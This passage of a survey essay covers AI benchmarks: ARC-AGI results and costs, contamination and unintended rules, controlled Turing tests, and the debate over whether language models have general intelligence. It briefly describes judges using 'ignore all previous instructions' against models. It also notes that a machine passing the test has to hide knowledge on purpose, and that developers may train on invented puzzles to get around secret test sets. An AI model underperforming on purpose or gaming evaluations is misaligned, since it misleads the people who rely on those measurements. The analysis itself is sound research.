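| Average person, on an easier public set | 64% | About $5 |

With the larger number of attempts, the system solved about 12 more puzzles out of 100 and cost about $453,000 more to run, or roughly $38,000 for each extra puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC tests, found that one system could be more than a thousand times as efficient as another with similar accuracy. Chollet's formula includes knowledge and practice but not money, though ARC Prize has required every score to be reported with its cost since o3.

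OpenAI had also trained the preview on about 300 of the public training puzzles, or 75% of them. ARC's makers had published those puzzles for training, and the hidden ones follow other rules. But practice on 300 puzzles raises E in Chollet's formula and may lower D, so the preview's score indicates less intelligence than the same score from a system that had never seen one. Training on those puzzles probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the contest entrants could use them too and scored at most 53.5%, though with far less computing power.

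ARC Prize could not measure how much that training helped because it had not tested a copy of the preview without it. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 could not settle the question either, because it had less computing power for each answer and OpenAI had adapted it for chat. OpenAI also said that this version had no direct training on ARC, but ARC Prize pointed out that its training data probably included some of the puzzles from the internet.

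Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks. In the same article, he said that a large combination of low-compute contest programs could by then score 81% on the private puzzles. Programs built for ARC could therefore come close to o3's score, but their success is much weaker evidence of general ability than o3's, because their developers designed them only for this kind of puzzle.

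### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a second version in March 2025, and the original became known as ARC-AGI-1. The new puzzles have the same format but require several steps of reasoning or combine rules that interact. The organisers tested them on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve every puzzle. An average puzzle took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version.

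Chollet had predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. In spring 2025 the released version scored under 3%, so its earlier success did not carry over to harder puzzles of the same kind. The drop doesn't prove that the earlier success was meaningless, because the new puzzles take people ten times as long.

The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. Commercial models had reached about 54% by that December, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. In 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Chen's system ran offline and took the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (EconoTimes, 2026, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*).

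Another strong system resembles the program search of 2020, but with a language model in place of the fixed library. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how several copies of an openly available model each write and test their own programs for a puzzle. Another stage then inspects and revises the results. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard.

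At the other extreme, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on that leaderboard. A model that small can hold very little general knowledge, but this one beat the previous year's winning score. A system can therefore be good at ARC puzzles while having hardly any other ability.

The makers of ARC now doubt that the first two versions still measure what they were meant to. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could get around the secrecy of the test puzzles. A model invents ARC-style puzzles, solves them, checks the answers automatically and then trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, nearly any hidden puzzle will resemble one the model has practised on, so the model hardly needs to learn anything new during the test.

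The foundation believes that something like this has happened, by design or by accident. It cites reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour codes, such as "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", though its instructions had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that training.

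### Whether models find the intended rule

ARC counts an answer as right whatever rule produced it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined the rules models used on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles with 30 for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had reported that GPT-4 was still far behind people on these puzzles.

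Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for two things in each answer: the output grid and a rule, in ordinary language, for turning inputs into outputs. They took the human rules from an earlier study in which people had drawn the output and typed an explanation. One researcher sorted each rule into one of three groups and a second checked the decision:

- An intended rule uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
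- An unintended rule fits all the examples but uses something else.
- An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples.

Claude, Gemini and o3 each used a different rule on the puzzle with the top and bottom shapes. Claude removed the top and bottom shapes, as intended. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. And o3 removed all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit the examples.

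An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the input is a row of colours, represented as numbers, and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and take the second smallest. The table shows what both rules give for invented rows in which every number appears once.

| Input row | Intended rule: the middle colour | Claude's rule: the second-smallest number |
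|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 4 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 2 4 | 2 | 4 |

Only the third row distinguishes the rules. The colour numbers mean nothing in ARC, so a solver who saw only the colours could not have found Claude's rule. That rule happened to produce the right answer in the real puzzle, so an ordinary score would have counted it as a success.

The next table gives results when models received the grids as digits and could run code. The last column is the first column multiplied by the share of correct answers that came with an intended rule. For o3, that is 75.6% × 73%, or about 55%.

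| Solver | Puzzles answered correctly | Correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule | Puzzles solved by the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | About 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | About 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | About 44% |
| People | 73% | About 7%, plus 19% unclear | 54% to 68% |

The human range is wide because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People were 13 points ahead of o3 if everyone who wrote those unclassified rules had found the intended rule but explained it badly, and about level with o3 if none of them had found it. The first case is more likely, since people paid to solve puzzles have little reason to write careful explanations, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

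A model might not have followed the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing stated rules with the models' answer grids, and the two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. Models also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rules fell into the same group all three times in only a little over half of the cases, so the percentages are more reliable than any single example.

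The comparison is also weak because people saw pictures while the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would start sorting them too. When the models received pictures instead, their scores fell sharply. With code to help, o3 answered only 29.2% of the puzzles correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often understood the puzzle but failed to draw the answer, so its score understated how many puzzles it understood.

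Whether an unintended rule counts against a model depends on what ARC is supposed to measure. Chollet's formula would give some credit for finding any working rule from three examples. But he also presented ARC as a measure of "human-like" intelligence, and rules about colour numbers are not what he had in mind. They are also less useful, because they stop working when the colours change.

### ARC-AGI-3

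The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan a way to get there. The player also has to decide which evidence to collect, which the grid puzzles did not require because they showed all the evidence at once.

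*ARC-AGI-3* describes several precautions against shortcuts. Random play must not win a level more than once in 10,000 attempts. To check that two games differ, the designers looked for one program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. They published 25 easier games as a demonstration and withheld 110 harder ones, many with mechanics that the public games don't contain.

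Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The score for a level is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the machine took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who finished the level. A machine that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and later levels count for more. A cap limits the credit for beating people. The test stops a machine that takes more than about five times the human number of actions, so even one that finished every level as slowly as allowed would score about 4%. At the launch the best model scored 0.50%, so the models were failing most levels altogether.

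In May, the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores rose quickly after that.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
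| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not given |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps track of what has happened. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this setup had lowered GPT-5.6's scores. One of the two settings preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other condenses the history when it gets too long.

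The foundation had originally refused to count scores from special harnesses, because a harness may contain its designers' knowledge of the games. It had good evidence for this, since one university team's harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 99% with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program. But Zeng's team used the public games, on which a program that replays human moves scores 100%. They also reran low-scoring games with another model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent software had raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%.

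OpenAI's two settings are different, because remembering one's own reasoning is useful for almost any long task. People playing these games remember why they made their previous move, so the last column is the fairer comparison with them. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

Machines have met the standard the foundation set in advance for beating the test, which was to match human efficiency on games they had never seen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand and used them to plan, which is close to what the designers wanted to see. Its best run cost about $340 a game, while the people who tested the games earned roughly $20 for each one they solved.

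The score counts what a machine does during a game but not how it prepared, so it covers only part of the E in Chollet's formula. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games that have no instructions, as the foundation suspects developers did with grid puzzles. The hidden games make such training less effective, but they can't rule it out.

### Replacing a test after a pass

Machines have now passed three tests in the series, and a fourth is on the way. Critics can take this as a sign that each test measured something narrower than its makers claimed. In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC could measure general fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and allow fair comparisons with people. o3 scored 82.8% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles with its cheaper setting, while people averaged 64%. If the claim was right, o3 had more fluid intelligence than an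 average person, yet Chollet wrote that it still failed "some very easy tasks". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The small model's score of 35.69% supports this, as do the unintended rules.

Others see real progress followed by a higher standard, the pattern McCorduck complained about. The ARC score hardly moved during years of building larger language models, then jumped when models began to reason before answering. ARC Prize (2025) therefore credits the test with having "pinpointed" the arrival of reasoning systems. Much better programming tools followed within a year. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the score rose along with other abilities it should be related to. This is only moderate evidence for the test's validity, because nearly every AI score rose over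 the same period.

These two readings are compatible, because a test can detect a real advance and still be too narrow to certify general intelligence. They differ on whether the makers of ARC had promised more, and Chollet's record on this is mixed. The 2019 paper and the name "ARC-AGI" both encourage people to treat a pass as a milestone. But when o3 passed, he wrote that ARC was "not an acid test for AGI", and that he had repeated this dozens of times that year. He proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

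By that criterion, replacing a test is part of the measurement, and how long each test lasts is a result. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 at most 21 months and ARC-AGI-3 about six. But no one can ever be sure that the criterion has been met, because a failure to find such a task may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. The criterion is also very strict, since a machine that could do almost every job would fall short if people could still design one easy game that it could not win.

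ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, may depart from the criterion. Faisal reports that it will test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The organisers mention a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. If most people could not solve the new tasks either, a machine's failure would no longer show that it lacks something ordinary people have.

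## A controlled Turing test is passed, and what was concluded from it, 2024 to 2026

The Turing test has hardly changed since 1950, while the makers of ARC have designed a new test each time machines passed the old one. But few people had run the Turing test under controlled conditions with enough conversations to rule out luck. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began publishing the results of such a test in March 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results, including those of a repeat with longer conversations.

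With two colleagues, they had earlier run a simpler version in which each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was a person. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54% of conversations and GPT-4o in 77%. But judges in that version have nobody to compare the machine with, and may call it a person because they assume everyone is. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and knows that exactly one is human. Judges in earlier three-party tests had correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

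### The experiment

Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a definition of passing after seeing the results. They recruited 126 undergraduates at their university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. In each round, the judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person.

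The researchers included ELIZA, the therapist program from the 1960s, among the machines to check that the judges were paying attention. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two prompts, the written instructions given to a model before a conversation. In the minimal prompt, the researchers explained the game, listed some recent news and added, "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." In the persona prompt, they also told the model to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models.

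The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human, over 1,023 games.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 36% |
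| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 21% |

### What 50% and 73% mean

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if judges picked it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%, the rate expected if they can't tell the two players apart. Among the Prolific workers, even ELIZA nearly reached the 30% that news outlets had accepted as a pass in 2014.

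One weakness of the rule is that a small experiment is less likely to find a significant difference. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt passed among the Prolific workers at 42% because it played only 76 games there. The same rate over the 254 games it played with the persona would have been a clear failure. LLaMa's pass among the undergraduates is also weak evidence that it was indistinguishable from a person, since its true rate could have been from about 36% to 55%.

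The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't depend on this rule, because its rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. The judges chose the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they weren't all guessing.

A perfect imitation of a typical person would score 50%, so GPT-4.5's score of 73% means the judges noticed a difference but usually drew the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time. Participants couldn't discover this during the experiment because Jones and Bergen didn't tell them whether their verdicts were correct.

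Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, had already objected to GPT-4's score of 54% in the simpler version. They argued that no machine should be able to outperform people at being human, so a score above 50% shows that the experiment is flawed. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit a judge's idea of a person better than most people do. They add that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had pretended to be an introverted 19-year-old.

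This explanation is convincing, but it means the score depends on what people currently believe about AI. Some judges took ELIZA for the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. As people become familiar with the style of new models, they could judge the same conversation differently.

### What the judges asked

Turing had imagined questions about sonnets, sums and chess, but the judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games. They made small talk in 61%, asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, and asked directly whether the other player was human in 19%.

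The judges who did best typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried to override the model's instructions with a command like "ignore all previous instructions". Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish in 1991 as a way to expose his own program. Few judges tried either method, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, probably because models are trained on so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind.

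The judges most often explained their verdicts by citing a player's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many could give no reason beyond a feeling. Judges were more accurate when they noticed how a player handled questions, or that a player didn't know something "that any AI should know". To pass, a machine therefore has to hide much of its knowledge, as Turing expected when he described one making arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

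### Humanlikeness and intelligence

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test may now measure humanlikeness and not intelligence directly. In 1950, a machine would have failed mainly because it lacked intelligence. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so "the real issue isn't raw brainpower".

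Their own scores support this conclusion. By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, scores on a test of intelligence should agree with other signs of intelligence. GPT-4o can write computer programs and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, but with the minimal prompt it did no better than ELIZA, which rearranges its users' sentences. GPT-4.5's score doubled when the researchers gave it a persona, although the model was the same.

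A low score is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks intelligence, but a high score could still be good evidence that a system has it. Turing offered his test only as a sufficient condition for intelligence. Jones and Bergen argue that a model can fail for superficial reasons but cannot pass by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with.

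They didn't test this by giving the persona to a weak program, but Rahimov's team ran a similar experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, a model about 400 times smaller than the LLaMa model in the San Diego study. In five-minute, three-party tests, it fooled 2 of 29 judges without a persona and 9 of 31 with one. The persona seems to have helped, but the model still fooled only 29% of judges, so GPT-4.5's success must have depended on something more. That could simply be skill at casual conversation, since most of the judges asked for little else.

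### The persona's author

Critics also object that people wrote the persona. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) compares the San Diego prompts with Eugene Goostman, the program that pretended to be a 13-year-old boy. In the simpler version of the test, the San Diego researchers had told GPT-4 that it was "not very knowledgeable about stuff" and "pretty bad at math". The persona of an introverted teenager gives a model a similar excuse for short or uninformative answers.

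Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions from someone, and that a model with no prompt would fail because it would say it was an AI. Developers could also train a model to seem human without a prompt. These replies help show that a machine can pass, but they are less helpful if a pass is supposed to demonstrate intelligence, because working out how to seem human was part of the problem and the researchers did much of that work. The minimal prompt gave the models the goal, but they couldn't reliably find a way to achieve it. Chollet had credited Evans rather than the ANALOGY program with solving IQ-test puzzles, and the researchers deserve some of the credit here for the same reason.

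### Longer and stricter tests

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with a 15-minute limit, because five minutes is a short time for two conversations at once. They recruited 205 new Prolific workers, bringing the total to nearly 500 participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

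Both GPT-5 and LLaMa passed, but the extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's rate fell from 65% in the shorter games and ELIZA's fell from 27%, though either fall could be due to chance. GPT-5's lower score can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's 76%, because the model and the time limit both changed.

In a test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and let each game continue until the judge had decided. The judge and the human player sat in separate rooms, and the average game lasted about 14 minutes. Judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, and the team concluded that claims that AI had passed the Turing test were premature.

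The researchers suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes, but their results don't show this. Longer games were no more accurate than shorter ones, though with only one mistake in 37 games there was little variation to explain. The model and the prompt probably mattered more. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and the researchers had told it to play a student at the university but also to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences". Judges in San Diego identified GPT-4o, which had only the minimal prompt, as the machine 79% of the time in five minutes.

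The study by Temtsin's team does provide a baseline that had been missing since 1950. Turing asked whether judges would be wrong about the machine as often as they are when a man pretends to be a woman. The team also ran that version of the game, and judges were right in 16 of 37 games, so they were wrong 57% of the time. Judges were wrong about GPT-4.5 73% of the time and about GPT-5 59% of the time. Both rates would meet Turing's standard, although those judges played under different conditions. With so few games, the 57% is also statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

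Researchers varied the setting of the Turing test in several 2026 studies. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a preregistered test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put people and AI models in group chats. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken dialogues.

| Test | System | Conditions | Correct verdicts |
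|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with a persona | Up to 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| *Cultural Competence in Context* | A language model | Finnish setting | 47%, with 8% undecided |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B with a persona | 5 minutes, with a bonus for correct verdicts | 71% |
| *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* | Several language models | Group chats | 72% |
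| *Human or Machine?* | Speech systems | Spoken dialogues | 73% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No time limit | 97% |

The Finnish model passed, but it was tested in only 36 games, so judges who were right two-thirds of the time could easily have produced the same result. In the group chats, the AI models wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, which a better prompt might have prevented. The results varied, which is a reason to treat a pass as applying to the particular model, prompt and judges tested.

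It is still unclear how much expert judges would change the results. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots, but a person who uses chatbots every day may never have practised detecting one. The judges in New Zealand had no special expertise either, because Temtsin's team excluded people from computer science and philosophy to follow Turing, who said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers, giving them practice with feedback and extending the conversations to an hour or more.

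### From a record of successes to general intelligence

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a much broader claim by four researchers, most of them at the same university. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that current language models already have general intelligence. (One of the four is the linguist Leon Bergen, not the Bergen who ran the Turing test.) Their argument, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes at length, has roughly these steps:

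1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Individual people have general intelligence, even though they make mistakes and nobody masters every field.
3. We conclude that other people have it from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
4. Language models now do things that would easily convince us in a person's case.
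5. The same evidence should count equally for a machine, so language models have general intelligence too.

This is an inference to the best explanation. General intelligence is supposed to explain all the successes together better than anything else does, though no single success proves the conclusion.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, says Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels. The first is adequate conversation, as the Turing test requires. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they didn't require because few people achieve it. They held that the best models had already reached the first two.

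The Turing test is thus a small part of their case, which does not depend on it. If the test mostly measures humanlikeness, as Jones and Bergen believe, it adds little to the evidence from mathematics and science.

### Whether performance shows intelligence

The psychologist Gary Marcus, with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* accuses Chen and colleagues of confusing success at tasks with intelligence. Marcus and his co-authors argue that high scores are poor evidence of how a system will cope with unfamiliar situations, because developers can train models for particular tests. Their example of a misleading pass, Eugene Goostman, is a weak one to use against the San Diego results, because Jones and Bergen's judges compared the machine with a real person and could usually detect ELIZA.

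They also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly. In a more recent comparison, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

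Both examples show that a narrow test can mislead, but they support wider and harder tests of behaviour rather than dismissing behaviour as evidence. A tester could expose the pigeons' limits by giving them other tasks, and the researchers discovered the models' overconfidence by observing the models' behaviour. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) gives a similar case from law. The commenter reports that models decide cases more like law students than like judges because they learn from written opinions, which leave out many of the judges' real reasons. Kapor had made much the same argument about tacit knowledge when he bet against Kurzweil in 2002.

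Later results soon weakened some of the factual claims in Marcus and his co-authors' reply. They had dismissed AI solutions to some of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems as mostly rapid searches through known techniques. Later in 2026, AI models disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions and proved VP ≠ VNP, results that are much harder to dismiss in this way. Their claim that models can't cope reliably with new situations is also harder to defend now that GPT-6 Astra has played unfamiliar video games more efficiently than a typical human. By contrast, their complaints that models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set their tasks concern what general intelligence should include.

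### Whether people and machines are comparable black boxes

Other critics don't accept that behaviour which shows intelligence in people also shows it in machines. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat the two as comparable black boxes that we can judge only by their output. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and we can't explain human behaviour without appealing to intelligence. But engineers built language models to predict text, and Vannacci considers that mechanism enough to explain what they do. On this view, establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

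No machine could meet this condition, because a machine's workings fully explain its behaviour. Vannacci accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, so the condition must be too strict. Likewise, a complete account of the brain would not show that people lack intelligence. Saying that a model predicts text also explains very little about how it solves a particular problem. As Leon Bergen told Johnson, researchers still have no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

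The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection in the comments on the Daily Nous article. He begins with Block's imaginary machine that looks up its replies in a table. That machine is a counterexample to the first step of Chen and colleagues' argument if they meant that step as a strict definition, but behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence.

Maudlin then argues that an inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know, including how the test-taker came to exist. A quick look is normally enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if we know that many people have spent years making things that only look like fruit. Similarly, he thinks we can reasonably draw a conclusion from a person's answers that we would not draw from a machine's.

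People who answer well without help nearly always understand the subject, whereas machines have often found other ways to the right answers. Chen and colleagues' demand for equal treatment is therefore too simple, because the same behaviour can be stronger evidence from a person than from a machine. But Maudlin's argument doesn't establish that the inference from behaviour to intelligence fails for today's models. A shopper who suspected a fruit was fake could cut it open or taste it, and a tester can likewise check whether a model still succeeds when the known shortcuts are removed. The more varied and unfamiliar the tasks a model can do, the less plausible it becomes that shortcuts explain all its successes.

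### What counts as a cognitive task

The definition of general intelligence is also in dispute. Marcus and his co-authors accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening an older definition, which they trace to Legg and Hutter, that requires a system to achieve its goals across many environments. Chen and colleagues answer that intelligence does not require goals of one's own, since an oracle that spoke only when asked a question could still be intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that one could reasonably hold that *general* intelligence includes forming new goals when circumstances change.

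A similar problem is whether general intelligence requires physical abilities. Chen and colleagues point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, and they call requiring physical abilities of a machine an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story replies that their own definition is anthropocentric, because it refers to tasks humans can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, and it isn't obvious why these should be left out.

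Chen and colleagues disagree most directly with Chollet over learning. Language models need far more examples than children do, and Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. The two masters do play equally well, but if they started with the same knowledge and practised equally hard each year, the faster one is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

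## Reviews of benchmark validity and attempts to measure one general ability, 2021 to 2026

Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Nobody can test a machine on all of those tasks, so anyone measuring general intelligence has to choose some and argue that the results would carry over to the rest.

### The museum of everything

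*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares the broad benchmarks of its time to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* storybook. The museum supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world, and its rooms include a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a room for things that can tickle you. When Grover, the visitor, thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

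Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks. ImageNet had 20 times as many categories as the most popular earlier image benchmarks, and one of its creators called it an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Raji and colleagues argue that even a larger dataset contains only a particular selection of images or tasks. Benchmark makers had mostly used whatever tasks were easy to get rather than starting from a theory of vision or language. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff had earlier complained that many researchers competed to classify irises and mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

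Shared tests worked well in the 1980s, when American researchers used them to compare speech recognition and translation programs. Those tests resembled practical jobs, so people could check whether a better score meant a better program. Tests of "language understanding" don't correspond to a particular job, so there is nothing as definite to check their scores against.

The museum comparison is slightly too strong, because a finite sample can represent something far larger. A pollster can learn about a whole country from a thousand people chosen at random, but the pollster knows who lives there. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that need intelligence, so a benchmark score supports conclusions about tasks like those in the test, and each broader conclusion needs its own evidence. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE could in principle test something fairly well defined, which is whether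 a system can use what it learned about language from one task in another.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues later checked how benchmark makers choose and defend their tasks. They began with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by the language model GPT-4o mini left 522. Human reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine specialists filled in a questionnaire about the benchmarks.

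| What the reviewers found | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability under test | 78.2% |
| Tasks chosen only because they were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Tasks chosen partly for that reason | A further 27.0% |
| At least some tasks chosen at random | 17.1% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| A comparison with human scores | 32.4% |
| Statistical tests or margins of error | 16.0% |
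| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, like those of "harmlessness". Since 78.2% of the 445 benchmarks had a definition, only about 41% had one that is widely agreed on (0.782 × 0.522). The lack of agreed definitions is a more serious fault than the lack of statistics, because readers who know how many questions a test has can work out a rough margin of error, but they can't supply a definition that the makers never settled on.

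The percentages are approximate. A second reviewer read 46 of the articles, and the reviewers' average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review left out tests that companies publish outside conferences, such as SWE-bench Verified, and it counted good practices without testing whether benchmarks that follow them predict anything better.

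Bean and colleagues drew up eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear about testing reasoning through school arithmetic, but mixes reading comprehension with logic |
| Measure only that ability | The makers gave their own model a calculator, but did not build one into the test |
| Choose representative tasks | Varied questions, checked by people, but no reworded versions |
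| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | All the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret set of questions |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large test, with repeated runs and standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Not done |
| Justify the test's validity | Explains how it improves on earlier mathematics tests, but not how it relates to logical reasoning in general |

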